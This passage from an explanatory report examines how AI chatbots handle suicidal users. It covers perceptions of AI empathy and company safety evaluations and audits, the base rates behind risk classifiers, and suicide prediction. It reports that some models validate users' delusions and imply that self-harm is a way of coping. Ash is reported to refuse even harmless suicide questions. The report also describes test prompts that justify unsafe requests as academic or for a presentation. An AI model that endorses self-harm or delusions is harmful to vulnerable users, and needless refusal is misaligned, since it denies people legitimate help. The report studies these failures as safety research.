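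Professional training may not remove this reaction. In a small study reported in PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, trainee therapists also rated the same conversation differently depending on whether it was labeled AI or human.

In daily life people usually know when they are talking to a chatbot, and they can choose someone else. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, gave people this choice in four studies. In the last, 148 adults described six situations from their own lives and chose each time whether a human or ChatGPT-4o should reply. They chose a human 58% of the time, though about a quarter of them chose the AI for most of their situations. They later read some of the replies, correctly labeled as human or AI, and rated the AI's about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale, both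 for empathy and for making them feel heard. The AI had no robust lead on authenticity or on how connected they felt to the responder.

Those ratings are harder to interpret because people chose which situation to give to the AI. Each person rated the AI's reply to that situation and a human's reply to a different one. If people reserve the subjects that matter most for a human, the human has the harder task. The AI's lead also depends heavily on the quality of the human replies. In two earlier studies with invented situations, the AI scored about 0.8 points higher than undergraduate assistants but only 0.2 higher than a selection of good human replies, some from crisis responders.

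None of these experiments recruited people in a suicidal crisis. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), who studied emotional support after minor everyday upsets, say they don't know whether their findings extend to more serious emotional problems. The same caution applies to the rest of this research.

### The case that engineering cannot close the gap

The labelling experiments show that people value the same words less when they think software wrote them. Some psychologists and philosophers consider this reaction reasonable. Anat Perry, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who worked on the Rubin studies, set out an early version of the argument in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023). Empathy takes effort, and people have limited time and concern, so when someone gives you theirs, you learn that you matter to them. A chatbot's reply takes no such effort and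 would go to anyone who typed the same message, so it doesn't show that you matter, however good the wording.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) goes further, and argues that human empathy also lets people update their expectations about how close a relationship is and whether the other person will be there in future. Empathy that is automated or takes little effort is a weaker signal. If this is right, a company can't restore the signal by making its chatbot's replies more moving. The loss could be especially serious for a suicidal person who feels like a burden.

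Other critics think the limit lies in the software itself. *Why care resists coding* draws on an argument by the philosopher Carlos Montemayor and colleagues that empathy is a limit in principle for medical AI, one that better design or more computing power would not remove. It adds that a simulation can reproduce the outward signs of empathy without its moral basis, which includes being accountable to a vulnerable person.

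Treatment depends on an alliance between therapist and client. Moore and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o and the Llama models on hidden suicide risk in 2025, argued that this alliance needs a partner with an identity and something at stake. A chatbot has nothing at stake, whereas a therapist whose client gets worse may lose sleep over it and may have to answer for a mistake.

Such arguments are common in the literature on therapy chatbots, but evidence is scarcer. In *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 articles, 29 of which discussed empathy and humanness. One argued that a chatbot without a self cannot reciprocate, and that this could harm the patient. Only 11 of the 101 used empirical methods.

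### The case that felt benefit may be enough

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, leave open whether software can have empathy and ask how its words make people feel. They argue that feeling understood is a real benefit to a lonely person. People can be moved by a television character they know is fictional, and they may feel cared for by a chatbot in the same way.

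They also argue that human empathy has serious faults. People tire of it, avoid giving it to strangers and give it more readily to members of their own group. Working conditions make this worse. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* reports that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and electronic records, and that at least a third of general practitioners worldwide report burnout. By contrast, the psychologist Desmond Ong says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* that a chatbot is available at 2 a.m. and for as long as the user wants.

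Inzlicht and colleagues suggest that the label may matter less as people get used to AI, since good experiences with it seem to make people more open to its advice.

They also concede that a chatbot that sympathises with everything may encourage harmful behaviour, and that people who grow used to endless sympathy may be disappointed by the restrained, conditional sympathy of friends and end up lonelier.

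Both sides accept that human concern is scarce. Perry thinks this is part of what makes it valuable, while Inzlicht and colleagues see it as the reason many people who need concern get none.

### What the experiments say about each side

Perceived effort matters, as Perry argues. Wenger and colleagues found that participants felt more heard when they thought a responder had tried harder, and in two of the studies this link was significantly stronger for human responders than for AI. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, Perry (2026) reports that perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support in further experiments.

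But in all four of Wenger's studies, participants thought the AI had put more effort into its replies than the humans had. They may have been judging how detailed the replies were, or answering as if the AI were a person. In either case, people don't automatically discount a chatbot's words just because writing them took it no effort.

The experiments only weakly test the claim about future commitment, because nearly all the human replies came from strangers who would never write again. For a person in crisis, the important comparison is between AI and a friend or relative, whose clumsy message may be worth more than a stranger's eloquent one. Wenger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how AI would compare with someone the recipient knows.

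There is good evidence that people feel some benefit from a chatbot's empathy, but only for the minutes after they read a reply. In Yin's study, recipients scored well above the midpoint of the scale for feeling heard even when the reply was labelled as AI, so people do get something from simulated empathy. Whether they felt less alone a week later is unknown. Feeling heard also doesn't mean someone is safe, since suicidal users have reported both comfort and harm.

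There is little sign so far that people are getting used to the label. Zhao collected the replication data about three years after ChatGPT's release and found no reduction in the effect. The sample was too small to rule out a modest decline. A better test would follow the same people for months as they use a chatbot.

### Two possible fixes

A company could remove the penalty by hiding that software wrote the reply. The experiments suggest this would work, but it would deceive people when they are most vulnerable. Even Inzlicht and colleagues, who welcome empathic AI, call its use without transparency dishonest and manipulative.

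A more defensible approach is to have AI help a human supporter. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which an AI offered suggestions to people as they wrote replies to someone who needed emotional support. The suggestions led people to express more empathy, especially those who had found it difficult.

Recipients may not welcome such help, however. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice labelled as coming from a human and an AI together as no more empathic than advice labelled as coming from AI alone. Both scored about a quarter of a standard deviation below advice labelled as human. A crisis line that told callers about AI suggestions might therefore lose some of the perceived empathy gained from better wording. It could avoid the problem by using AI to train counsellors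 between shifts, so that they speak to callers in their own words.

BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that participants in the Rubin studies were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply rather than get an immediate one from a chatbot. A person at acute risk may not be able to wait that long, and if nobody else is awake, the realistic alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be no reply at all.

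### When warm words are unsafe

Chatbots already express plenty of empathy, and in a crisis more of it can do harm. Suppose a woman writes that she is worn out, nothing will ever change and she can't see the point of going on. A chatbot might reply that this sounds unbearable, anyone in her position would feel the same, and she has been strong for so long. Many readers would find this compassionate, but it doesn't ask whether she is thinking about suicide, and she could take "anyone would feel the same" as agreement that her situation is hopeless.

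The scales in the rating experiments would not measure either fault. Ovsyannikova's participants judged whether a reply reflected the writer's emotional state, whether it was compassionate and whether it was impersonal. Yin's recipients rated how understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for they felt. No item on either scale concerns safety, so a reply could get the top score without including any question about risk.

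One of the AI's strengths in those experiments could become a weakness in a suicidal crisis. Yin and colleagues found that Bing Chat was better than people at offering emotional support without too many practical suggestions, which can keep someone from feeling heard. That restraint suits someone torn over a job offer, but a suicidal person needs some practical suggestions, such as putting the means of suicide out of reach that night, even if a reply with fewer of them would feel kinder.

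Agreeing with a harmful belief is a separate danger from showing sympathy. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two in *Lost in Delusion*. They simulated 4,200 conversations between six models and 30 fictional users. The users' distress grew over 16 turns, until they spoke of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or hurting others. Each user had two versions, one of which tied the distress to a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission.

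The models recognised distress about equally often with and without a delusion, but they directed the user to support up to 4.5 times less often when a delusion was present. These failures were associated with a growing acceptance of the user's premises, not with validation of the user's emotions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B urged safety when the user described self-harm without the delusion, but treated the same behaviour as meaningful when the user gave it a spiritual purpose.

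Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for the three smaller open models. A chatbot can therefore be supportive without going along with everything the user believes. But simply training a model to be warmer may make it more likely to validate false beliefs, as happened in research cited by Aquilina and colleagues.

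Empathy ratings are also a poor target for training because people disagree about them. The annotators in this study agreed well on whether a reply was safe (alpha of 0.77 to 0.88) but much less on four aspects of its empathy (0.27 to 0.49). Training a chatbot to raise its empathy scores could also make its replies more pleasing without making them safer.

A chatbot can make the same distinction between a feeling and a belief when someone feels hopeless, although hopelessness is not a delusion and the study didn't test it separately. It could tell the exhausted woman that she sounds worn out and that exhaustion can make it seem as if nothing will ever change. It could then ask whether she is thinking about suicide. This reply is just as warm as the first one, and her answer would show how urgently she needs another person's help.

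## How far have training and safeguards reduced the failures?

AI companies have made their chatbots much less likely than in 2024 to give a suicidal person a dangerous reply, and Transluce's independent tests support this. But some of OpenAI's 2026 models did worse than their predecessors in the company's own simulated conversations about self-harm. Much of a chatbot's safety also comes from the instructions and software around the model, which other companies' products may lack.

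### The layers

Companies start with training. For its October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI drew on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped, some by writing ideal replies to mental health messages and others by rating replies from different models. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour and used them to teach the model. Training changes the model's replies, so it also helps people who use the model through another company's app. It makes a good reply more likely but can't guarantee one.

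If a conversation becomes sensitive, ChatGPT can route it to a safer model, such as a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before replying. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the models it released in July, reasoning helps a model follow specific guidelines. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on difficult conversations, the reasoning version followed the company's policy on self-harm slightly more often than the fast version (96.3% against 93.8%), but did so less often on other mental health crises, such as psychosis and mania (91.5% against 99.5%). Sending every sensitive conversation to the slower model could therefore make some replies worse.

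A separate classifier checks the user's messages for risk alongside the model. It doesn't write replies, so a request for a farewell note doesn't interfere with that task. Each system can also catch cases the other misses. If each missed 5% of people at risk, and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 0.25%. In practice they probably miss more than that, because signs too subtle for one to detect are often too subtle for the other.

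When the classifier detects a risk, it can trigger the crisis banner and switch the chatbot into a cautious mode, with stricter checks on the next few replies. This matters because someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts may then ask a question that would look harmless on its own.

### What "compliance" means

OpenAI tested the October 2025 version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 hard conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged 9% of the replies non-compliant with desired behaviour, down from 23% for the August version, a cut of about three fifths. It also estimated that non-compliant replies to real users had fallen by 65%. OpenAI separately tested long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and found that its latest models remained reliable more than 95% of the time.

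According to OpenAI, a reply was "compliant" if a language model grader found nothing in it that the company's own policy disallows. A reply could pass that check without doing what a crisis counsellor would do, such as asking whether the person has a plan. OpenAI used the same guides for training and scoring. That is a sensible way to test whether the training worked, but a model will probably do better on the standard its developer trained it to meet than on anyone else's.

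The clinicians' ratings are stronger evidence. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 52% fewer undesired replies on suicide and self-harm than with GPT-4o, 42% fewer on emotional reliance on the chatbot, and 39% fewer on psychosis, mania and similar crises. OpenAI gave only these relative figures, so the remaining risk is unclear. A 52% reduction would leave about 19 undesired replies in every 100 if GPT-4o had produced 40, but about five if it had produced ten.

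None of these figures measures the failure rate in everyday use. OpenAI chose hard cases, so the 9% doesn't mean that one suicidal user in eleven received a bad reply.

### Gains and losses in 2026

OpenAI has since replaced that model several times. In July 2026 it published self-harm scores for seven newer models on two tests. In one, the model replies to a difficult conversation based on real use, without ChatGPT's safeguards. In the other, a simulated user responds to the model and tries to draw out a bad reply over a long exchange. The table gives the percentage of replies that did not break OpenAI's policy.

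| Model | Difficult conversations from real use | Long conversations with a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the flagship) | 94.5 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (cheaper) | 96.2 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (cheapest) | 95.4 | 90.5 |

Scores on both tests rose until GPT-5.4 and then dropped. With the simulated user, GPT-5.4 broke the policy in 2.3% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 14.4%. Terra, which is cheaper and less capable than Sol, broke it in 5.3%. Yet Sol had the highest score of the seven models, 99.1%, in simulated conversations about other mental health crises. OpenAI reported the drop in self-harm scores but did not explain it.

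The drop doesn't mean that six times as many ChatGPT users received harmful replies, because the simulated users were trying to make the model fail. To estimate how Sol would behave in ordinary use, OpenAI had it rewrite the last reply in users' real conversations with GPT-5.5. Policy violations of all kinds were about as common as before, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from roughly 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. These results are reassuring about the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but GPT-5.5 had already done worse than GPT-5.4 on self-harm.

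OpenAI's next flagship model, released in September, addresses the problem in the invented case of Dana, whose five ordinary requests formed a worrying pattern. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. OpenAI repeated the test with a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. If Dana mentioned giving away her guitar in one chat on Monday and asked for the letter in a new one on Thursday, the system could in principle connect the two. However, this requires OpenAI to keep some record of what users disclose.

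OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. It also reports that Astra did at least as well as Sol across its safety evaluations and was less likely to refuse harmless requests. But Sol does much worse than GPT-5.4 in long conversations about self-harm, so Astra would too if it only matched Sol.

### What a page of instructions can do

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, compares the company's models with and without the system prompt it uses on claude.ai, its consumer site. The results show how much this easily added safeguard can contribute.

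Fable 5.1 has little room to improve in its replies to single messages about suicide and self-harm. Without a system prompt, it replied harmlessly to 99.3% of risky messages, and on claude.ai it did so for all of them. It refused fewer than 0.5% of harmless messages in either setting.

Long conversations were much harder for the models. Anthropic's policy experts wrote descriptions of users, and Claude Opus 4.6 played those users. A conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. The table gives the percentage of conversations that passed, with Anthropic's margins of error.

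| Model | On claude.ai | Without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94 (± 7) | 60 (± 14) |
| Opus 5 | 90 (± 9) | 69 (± 9) |
| Sonnet 5 | 90 (± 6) | 63 (± 10) |
| Fable 5 | 100 | 58 (± 14) |
| Mythos 5 | Not available there | 54 (± 14) |

Pass rates were 21 to 42 percentage points higher on claude.ai than without a system prompt, a gap too large to be chance. Without a system prompt, the models differed from one another by at most 15 points, and the margins of error are too wide to rank them. Companies that build on these models have to write instructions like claude.ai's themselves, which Anthropic encourages.

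Anthropic's experts also read the conversations and found that the new model asked users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts more often than Mythos 5 did. It also avoided promising that a call to a crisis line would never lead to contact with emergency services. But it sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, and it sometimes reinforced a user's fears about seeking help. Reinforcing fears is hard to correct because some of those fears are reasonable. A good counsellor would take a bad experience with a crisis line seriously, then help the person find support they could accept. Anthropic revised the system prompt before release, which partly fixed both faults.

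Anthropic had made similar repairs before. In June 2026, it found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at discussing suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with the problem by changing the claude.ai system prompt. In an earlier round of multi-turn tests, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. Fable 5.1's 60% without a system prompt looks like a return to about Opus 4.1's level, but the scores may not be comparable because Anthropic revises its tests from time to time.

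Anthropic has also tested newer models by having them continue real conversations that users had shared as feedback, including some that older Claude models had handled badly. This test is hard, and it is closer to the long chats in the lawsuits than a fresh simulated conversation is.

Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

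### Ash, a chatbot built around the layers

Slingshot AI trained Ash's underlying model on de-identified psychotherapy data and refined it with experts' annotations. The model is supposed to detect risk and provide crisis contacts itself. A second system checks only the user's messages, so a calm reply from the model can't affect its assessment.

Stamatis and colleagues describe the second system, which works in two steps. A fast filter converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses the list to flag possible references to suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned the filter to miss as few references as possible, so it produces many false positives. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the false positives. If it confirms a risk of suicide, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and ways to reach human support. Ash also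 enters a cautious mode, with closer monitoring of its replies, for up to five turns or until the session ends.

A hypothetical example shows why two steps are better than one. Suppose users send 100,000 messages, of which 50 suggest risk. The filter flags 49 of the 50, plus 2% of the rest, or about 2,000 harmless messages. If every flag triggered a banner, only one banner in 42 would be justified. Suppose the slower model then checks the flagged messages and confirms 47 of the 49 risky ones, along with 5% of the harmless ones, or about 100. If only confirmed flags triggered a banner, nearly one banner in three would be justified. The slower model would read only about 2% of all messages, but it would never see the one risky message that the filter missed.

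If a user mentions a suicide attempt from years ago, the banner may appear while Ash continues an ordinary conversation about it. This avoids one cause of the rejection users describe, which is a crisis message replacing the conversation.

### How Ash compares with general-purpose models

Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash's model, without the second system, on four published sets of prompts. One was the list of 30 questions about suicide, on which Ash avoided even the harmless ones. Another, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, has 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each followed by the excuse that the answer is for a presentation. The other two sets contain plainly unsafe requests and attempts to get around a refusal by calling the request hypothetical or academic. The team ran every prompt or scripted conversation 100 times.

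Ash produced enabling or harmful content for 8.4% of prompts about eating disorders, compared with 54% for general-purpose models, and for 9.9% of prompts about substance use, compared with 45%. On suicide and self-harm, the lowest rates in the study's summary were 0.4% for Ash and 29% for the general-purpose models.

These gaps probably overstate the benefit of a purpose-built model. The team ran the general-purpose models without a system prompt in nearly every test, and Anthropic's results suggest that good instructions can greatly improve such a model. A company choosing what to build on would learn more by comparing Ash with a general-purpose model given carefully written clinical instructions.

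### The audit of 20,000 conversations

Benchmarks consist largely of difficult prompts, so the team also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. The users had agreed to let researchers use their data. A model judge calibrated against psychologists' ratings checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it flagged a conversation that Ash's classifier had not, two licensed clinical psychologists reviewed it, and a third settled any disagreement.

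They found no case of suicide risk in which the user failed to receive crisis resources. In three conversations, a user mentioned self-harm without suicidal intent and got no crisis resources from either the model or the banner. That is 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those the judge had flagged, which implies about 790 flagged conversations. Three failures are so few that, allowing only for chance, the underlying rate among flagged conversations could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%.

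This is encouraging, and few companies have published anything like it. But Slingshot's staff led the study, and a case counted as a success if crisis resources appeared, even if the rest of the reply was poor.

The psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged, so the audit also could not catch disclosures that both the classifier and the judge missed. Both are likely to miss the same cases, such as a farewell that mentions neither death nor self-harm. The team calls its figure a lower bound. Suppose there were another 100 conversations with hints too subtle for the judge to detect, and Ash failed to offer help in 30 of them. The total would be 33 failures in about 890 conversations, or 3.7%, which is ten times the published rate.

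The audit could miss more failures in its second half because the threshold for human review rose. Psychologists read a September conversation if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. For December, they read only conversations flagged at least three times, so they did not see those flagged once or twice.

Clinicians could estimate how many disclosures were missed by reading a random sample of the conversations that nobody flagged, but the sample would have to be large. If they read 1,000 and found no missed disclosures, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%. That could still mean up to 58 missed cases across the roughly 19,200 unflagged conversations.

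### Better models or better clinical design?

The improvement may be due mainly to clinical design, meaning the instructions, checks and crisis procedures around a model. Alternatively, general-purpose models may be getting safer even without this design as they become more capable.

Anthropic's table supports the first explanation, since adding the claude.ai system prompt made more difference than changing the model. But a clinical purpose doesn't guarantee good clinical design. Every mental health chatbot in the 2025 Polish test fell short of the full standard. The underlying model also matters. When neither model had any instructions, Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to suicidal messages far more often than GPT-5 nano.

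The evidence that models become safer by themselves is weak. General-purpose models have improved since GPT-4o, but OpenAI's 2025 gains followed months of deliberate work with clinicians. Greater capability is not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the cheaper Terra and the older GPT-5.4. A more capable model may follow clinical instructions better, but people still have to write those instructions and retest them with every release.

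A direct comparison would test several models, each alone and with the same safeguards. Anthropic has done part of this with its own models. Slingshot could add to it by repeating the audit on a general-purpose model with Ash's filter and banner, using outside clinicians.

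## Which limits would remain with better engineering?

Better engineering can correct many of the failures found so far, but it can't supply information that a user never gives. If a chatbot overlooks a man's statement that he has been thinking about ending his life, it has missed a risk he expressed. If he has the same thoughts but asks only for help with a spreadsheet, the chatbot would have to infer a risk he is hiding. Even he may not know whether he will attempt suicide in the next month, so the chatbot could only predict it.

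"Detecting suicide risk" can mean noticing the risk people express in their messages or predicting what they will do, and progress in the first is not progress in the second. Noticing expressed risk can still improve a good deal. Recent models recognise nearly all explicit disclosures in tests, and checking whole conversations should help with indirect ones. Some errors will remain because some messages are ambiguous, and even clinicians who read the same conversation can disagree about how serious the risk is.

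Suicide risk is harder to detect when a person's messages don't reveal it. If two people send identical messages and only one of them is suicidal, no program that reads only those messages can tell them apart. A company could also give the program old conversations or health records, but that would reduce users' privacy. The chatbot could ask about suicidal thoughts, but many people don't answer truthfully or don't have such thoughts yet. Predicting suicide attempts has the least room to improve, because they depend partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as a quarrel or a friend's phone call.

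### How often is a flag right?

Even a classifier that rarely makes mistakes can be wrong most of the times it raises a flag, because so few messages express any risk. Its positive predictive value depends on the share of messages that show risk (p), the share of those that it catches (s) and the share of harmless messages that it flags by mistake (f). Of all messages, it flags s × p correctly and f × (1 − p) wrongly, so:

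Positive predictive value = (s × p) ÷ [(s × p) + f × (1 − p)]

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained signs of suicidal ideation or intent, which would be 500 in a million messages. The table shows what happens if a classifier catches 95% of them.

| In a million messages | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 475 | 475 |
| False flags | 9,995 | about 1,000 |
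| Positive predictive value | 4.5% | 32% |

Catching all 500 risky messages would raise the share of flags that are correct from 4.5% to only 4.8%. Reducing false alarms would therefore improve the reliability of flags far more than catching the last few risky messages would, although catching them still matters to the people who wrote them.

The same classifier's flags would almost always be right at a crisis line. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016) reports that about a quarter of callers to the American network were suicidal. If a quarter of messages showed risk, 97% of the flags would be right with the same 1% false alarm rate. An accuracy figure from a crisis service or a test full of suicidal messages is therefore a poor guide to how often flags will be right in ordinary use.

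Checking whole conversations helps partly because it gives the software fewer chances to be wrong. If someone sends 100 harmless messages in a week, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63%. Signs of risk are also more common among users than among messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If one check per user caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the other users, about one flag in eight would be right.

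A second stage, like the one in Ash, can further raise the share of flags that are correct. If a slower model kept 95% of the correct flags in the table's first column and discarded 95% of the false ones, nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. However, the system would miss 49 risky messages instead of 25. The gain would be smaller if both stages made the same mistakes, such as flagging a novelist's dialogue for a suicidal character.

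### What a false flag costs

How reliable a risk flag has to be depends on the response it triggers. In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) make this point about clinical tools and argue that a low positive predictive value may be acceptable if the response does no harm and has other benefits.

Acting does more good than harm when the positive predictive value is above C ÷ (B + C), where B is the average benefit of acting when someone is at risk and C is the average harm of acting when they aren't. Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but rough values show how much the choice of response matters.

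If a needed crisis banner does 100 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the app should show a banner whenever the chance that it is needed is above about 1%. The classifier whose flags are right 4.5% of the time would pass that threshold, even though it would show 21 needless banners for each needed one. Some users experience needless banners as rejection, so the app should show them without ending the conversation.

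An alert to a relative can do more good than a banner, but a false one frightens the relative and reveals something private. If the benefit of a correct alert were four times the harm of a false one, at least 20% of alerts would have to be correct to justify sending them. The classifier with the 1% false alarm rate would fall far short of that threshold. The one with the 0.1% rate would meet it, but would still send about two needless alerts for each needed one. Human review before an alert is another way to get above the threshold.

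A police visit needs much stronger evidence. A message can show some sign of suicidal thoughts, but a visit is justified only if the person is at acute risk and nothing gentler will keep them safe. If one in ten correct flags came from someone in that position, automatic visits would send the police to about 30 people who didn't need them for each one who did, even with the 0.1% false alarm rate. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) examines what can follow a call to a crisis line, including police violence and forced psychiatric intervention. Software alone should not send the police, because a human can ask follow-up questions and try other options first.

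### Predicting suicide

Researchers have tried to predict suicide for decades, with far more information than most chatbots have. Franklin and colleagues' meta-analysis of 365 studies from 50 years, *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), found that prediction was only slightly better than chance and had not improved over that time. The studies had rarely combined many risk factors, so Franklin and colleagues recommended moving to machine learning.

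Machine learning has become better at ranking people by suicide risk, but suicide is so rare that predictions that a particular person will die by it are still usually wrong. Belsher and colleagues reviewed 64 models, tested on more than 14 million people, in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most models had good overall accuracy, but in most, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

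*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* found that the 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of later suicide deaths, so the scores were informative. But only about one in 385 patients in that group (0.26%) died by suicide within 90 days. The other 52% of deaths followed visits with lower scores, so a "low risk" label can be correct on average and still apply to more than half of the people who die.

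*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal and colleagues, 2025) updated the evidence with a meta-analysis of 53 studies. The best group of algorithms was about ten times as likely to flag people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as people who did not. This table gives the positive predictive value of such an algorithm over one year in three populations.

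| Outcome and population | How common it is | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| Further self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

ChatGPT's users are much closer to the general population than to recent hospital patients. Spittal and colleagues judged the algorithms no better than older risk scales and too inaccurate to use for screening or for deciding who gets treatment.

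More complex models have helped little. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared several ways of predicting suicide attempts from health records. Of the mental health visits with the highest 1% of risk scores, 10.4% were followed by an attempt within 90 days when the simple model did the scoring, and 11.1% when the most elaborate one did. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* used a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The top 5% of its scores included 45% of the suicides over the next 180 days, but only about 1.6% of the veterans it flagged died by suicide in that time.

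A chatbot has access to what a person writes from hour to hour, which most health records don't include. This might improve short-term forecasts. But even if an algorithm were ten times as discriminating as the one in the table, only 1% of the people it flagged in the general population would die by suicide within a year.

Clinicians' forecasts are not much better. *Prediction of suicide attempts* studied 1,818 patients, about 13% of whom made an attempt within a month. Clinicians' assessments would rank a patient who made an attempt above one who did not 67% of the time over one month and 60% over six months, compared with 50% for guessing. Models in the same study that combined health records with patients' own answers could identify two thirds of those who made an attempt within a month, but about 70% of the patients they flagged did not make one in that time.

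### Why British guidance rejects risk scores

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes guidance for British clinicians. Based on such results, its *Self-harm* (2022) tells them not to use risk tools or low, medium and high risk categories to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can leave hospital. It tells them to focus instead on what the person needs and how to keep them safe, now and later.

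NHS England has since adopted the same position. According to NB Medical's *Staying safe from suicide beyond risk prediction*, NHS England's guidance notes that suicidal impulses fluctuate greatly and that some people have no plan minutes before they act. Simple questions may work as well as formal scores. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used* cites a study in which most scales were no better than clinicians' or patients' own ratings of the risk, and some were considerably worse.

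In *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel dispute the ban, arguing that NICE based firm recommendations on a review that included very little evidence. They prefer tools that estimate a probability to tools that divide people into high and low risk. Fazel helped develop one such tool, OxSATS, for people who have been to hospital after self-harm. They also cite an economic analysis of American primary care, in which a safety plan and follow-up calls would be worth their cost even if only 0.8% of the people flagged went on to attempt suicide.

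Seyedsalehi and Fazel's case for suicide prediction models is strongest for deciding who should get extra help, since mistakenly offering someone a safety plan does little harm, and weaker for deciding who can go without. They knew of no study that had tested whether using such a model improved patients' outcomes. The dispute matters little for a chatbot, because asking a user about suicide doesn't require a prediction.

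### How often do human helpers ask?

Crisis lines are a more useful comparison than forecasts because their staff also respond to strangers in distress, and their record is uneven. Joiner (2007) describes a study of calls to American hotlines in which helpers did not ask 723 of 1,431 callers about suicide. *Comparing Models of Helper Behavior to Actual Practice in Telephone Crisis Intervention* (2007), which monitored 2,611 calls to 14 centres, found that helpers did not assess suicide risk systematically and gave a few unacceptable responses.

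Not every omission was a mistake, since many people call crisis lines about other problems. But *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* shows that some suicidal callers go unnoticed. It followed up 801 people whom staff had classed as non-suicidal when they called in 2003 and 2004. Nearly 12% said they had had suicidal thoughts during the call or since.

These studies are about 20 years old, and services have different rules. In a later survey, *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, 26% of telephone counsellors said they never asked specific questions about suicide or did so only if the caller raised it, and their service did not require them to ask. Counsellors who felt well informed about suicide, or who held less stigma about depression, asked more readily. Researchers rated 241 calls for RAND's *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California* and found that centres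 varied widely in how closely staff followed guidelines on asking about suicide.

The same services still seem to help people. RAND found that most staff built a good rapport and that nearly half of callers were less distressed by the end of the call. All nine studies of telephone crisis lines in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, found less suicidal distress after the call. Part of that fall might have happened without a call, since people tend to ring at their worst moments. Even so, a helper can do a lot of good in other ways despite missing a question, so a chatbot may do little good even if it asks them all.

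### What standard should a chatbot meet?

Chatbots should be held to a higher standard than the average hotline worker of 20 years ago. Software doesn't get tired or embarrassed, so a company has little excuse if its chatbot fails to ask about safety when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. A fault in a popular model can also affect many more people than one counsellor's bad habit, because it can recur whenever someone writes something similar. Clear questions and a good referral are more important because a chatbot can't hear a voice break or stay with someone until a colleague arrives.

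Requiring a chatbot never to miss a suicidal user would be unreasonable, because the only sure way to do that would be to treat every user as suicidal. Many people also turn to a chatbot when they have nobody else to talk to, so the fair comparison is sometimes with no help at all.

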